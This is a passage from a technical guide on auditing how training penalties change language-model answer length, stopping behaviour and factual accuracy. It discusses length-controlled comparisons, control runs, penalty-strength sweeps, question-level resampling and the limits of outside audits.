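A length-controlled comparison shows which model does better when both write about the same amount. Giving models the same word limit doesn't ensure that they do. When *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) asked models for at most 1,000 words, Grok 4 averaged 280 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 881. The paper therefore grouped answers by actual word count before comparing how many arguments they covered.

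This method can show whether a penalty improves answers of a given length, but it hides any harm that comes from writing more. In case A above, the original and penalised models would look identical at equal length, although the penalised model's usual answers contain more errors. Equal length also doesn't guarantee equal content. The RLAIF-V version of LLaVA wrote slightly longer captions than the original but named only 2.2 kinds of object per caption, compared with 3.2. The auditor should report the ordinary comparison as well as the length-controlled one.

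When a problem has one final answer, the auditor can count the tokens that follow it. Wu (2025) did this while training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Test scores stopped improving before step 30 of 93, but the amount of text after the final answer continued to fall, so this change in stopping could not have been detected from test scores alone.

Most of the extra text came from a few very long responses, so the median and the share of very long endings are useful alongside the average. An auditor can't count the text after the final answer when a response never states that answer in the required format, as happens in many truncated responses. A biography has no final answer, so for factual writing an auditor could instead count the claims made after the response has covered every point on its checklist, though this measure is untested.

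### Controls

Additional training can change a model's output length even without a penalty. An audit of a training-time penalty therefore needs a comparison model trained on the same examples for the same number of steps, with the penalty set to zero.

Another version of the model should receive an equal penalty on random spans. These spans should match the real targets in length, position in the sentence and how likely the model was to write them, because most of the random words in the quantized-model experiment were too rare for a strong test. If the random penalty lengthens answers just as much as the real one, the cause is probably penalising spans in general. If only the real penalty does, the content of the targeted spans matters.

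The auditor should also test several penalty strengths, such as half, normal and double. An effect that grows with strength is less likely to be due to chance than one that appears at a single setting. Stopping probability, length and accuracy may start to change at different strengths, which would show whether a change in one leads to a change in the next. For example, a weak penalty might lower the stopping probability without adding a sentence, while a stronger one might add claims that are still mostly true.

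The audit should include questions about both well-known and obscure subjects and report the results separately. If the third link holds, the added claims should be less accurate on obscure subjects. An average over both groups could hide a serious problem in one of them.

Claims within one answer often share a mistake, so 2,000 added claims from 200 questions provide less evidence than 2,000 independent claims. Carlon and colleagues calculate their margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole questions, and Lee does the same with whole images. An audit of factual claims should also resample whole questions.

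### What an audit can miss

Outside users often can't run the fixed-text test because a commercial service may not reveal the stop token's probability. Where the service lets them supply the beginning of an answer, they can estimate that probability by requesting 200 continuations from the same point and counting how many stop immediately. If the true probability is 0.3, the estimate will usually fall between 0.24 and 0.36. This is precise enough to detect a fall from 0.6 to 0.3, but not one from 0.05 to 0.04.

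Reasoning is harder to inspect from outside. Most recent closed models don't provide their raw reasoning, according to Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, which uses the number of billed output tokens as a substitute. That count includes both the reasoning and the visible answer. *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) can separate truncation, wrong answers and excess length using only token counts and correctness, but these measures don't show whether the stopping probability changed.

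Fact-checking programs also make mistakes, which can hide part of a real difference in accuracy. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones. It would accept about 90% of a set of claims in which 92% are true, and 82% of a set in which 80% are true, so a gap of 12 percentage points would look like one of about 8. On obscure subjects, where sources are harder to find, a checker may instead exaggerate the decline. People should therefore check a sample of the added claims from each group of subjects.

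An audit of one task may not apply to another. The early stop reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's improvement on one set of images but only 20% on another, where training had barely reduced the number of objects the model found. Lai and colleagues tested both the behaviour they wanted to change and ordinary therapeutic conversations, and DPO nearly doubled reply length in both.

Developers need to repeat the audit as training continues and again on the version they release. In Yang and colleagues' K2-Horizon experiment, an audit during the plateau would have missed the later runaway growth in length.
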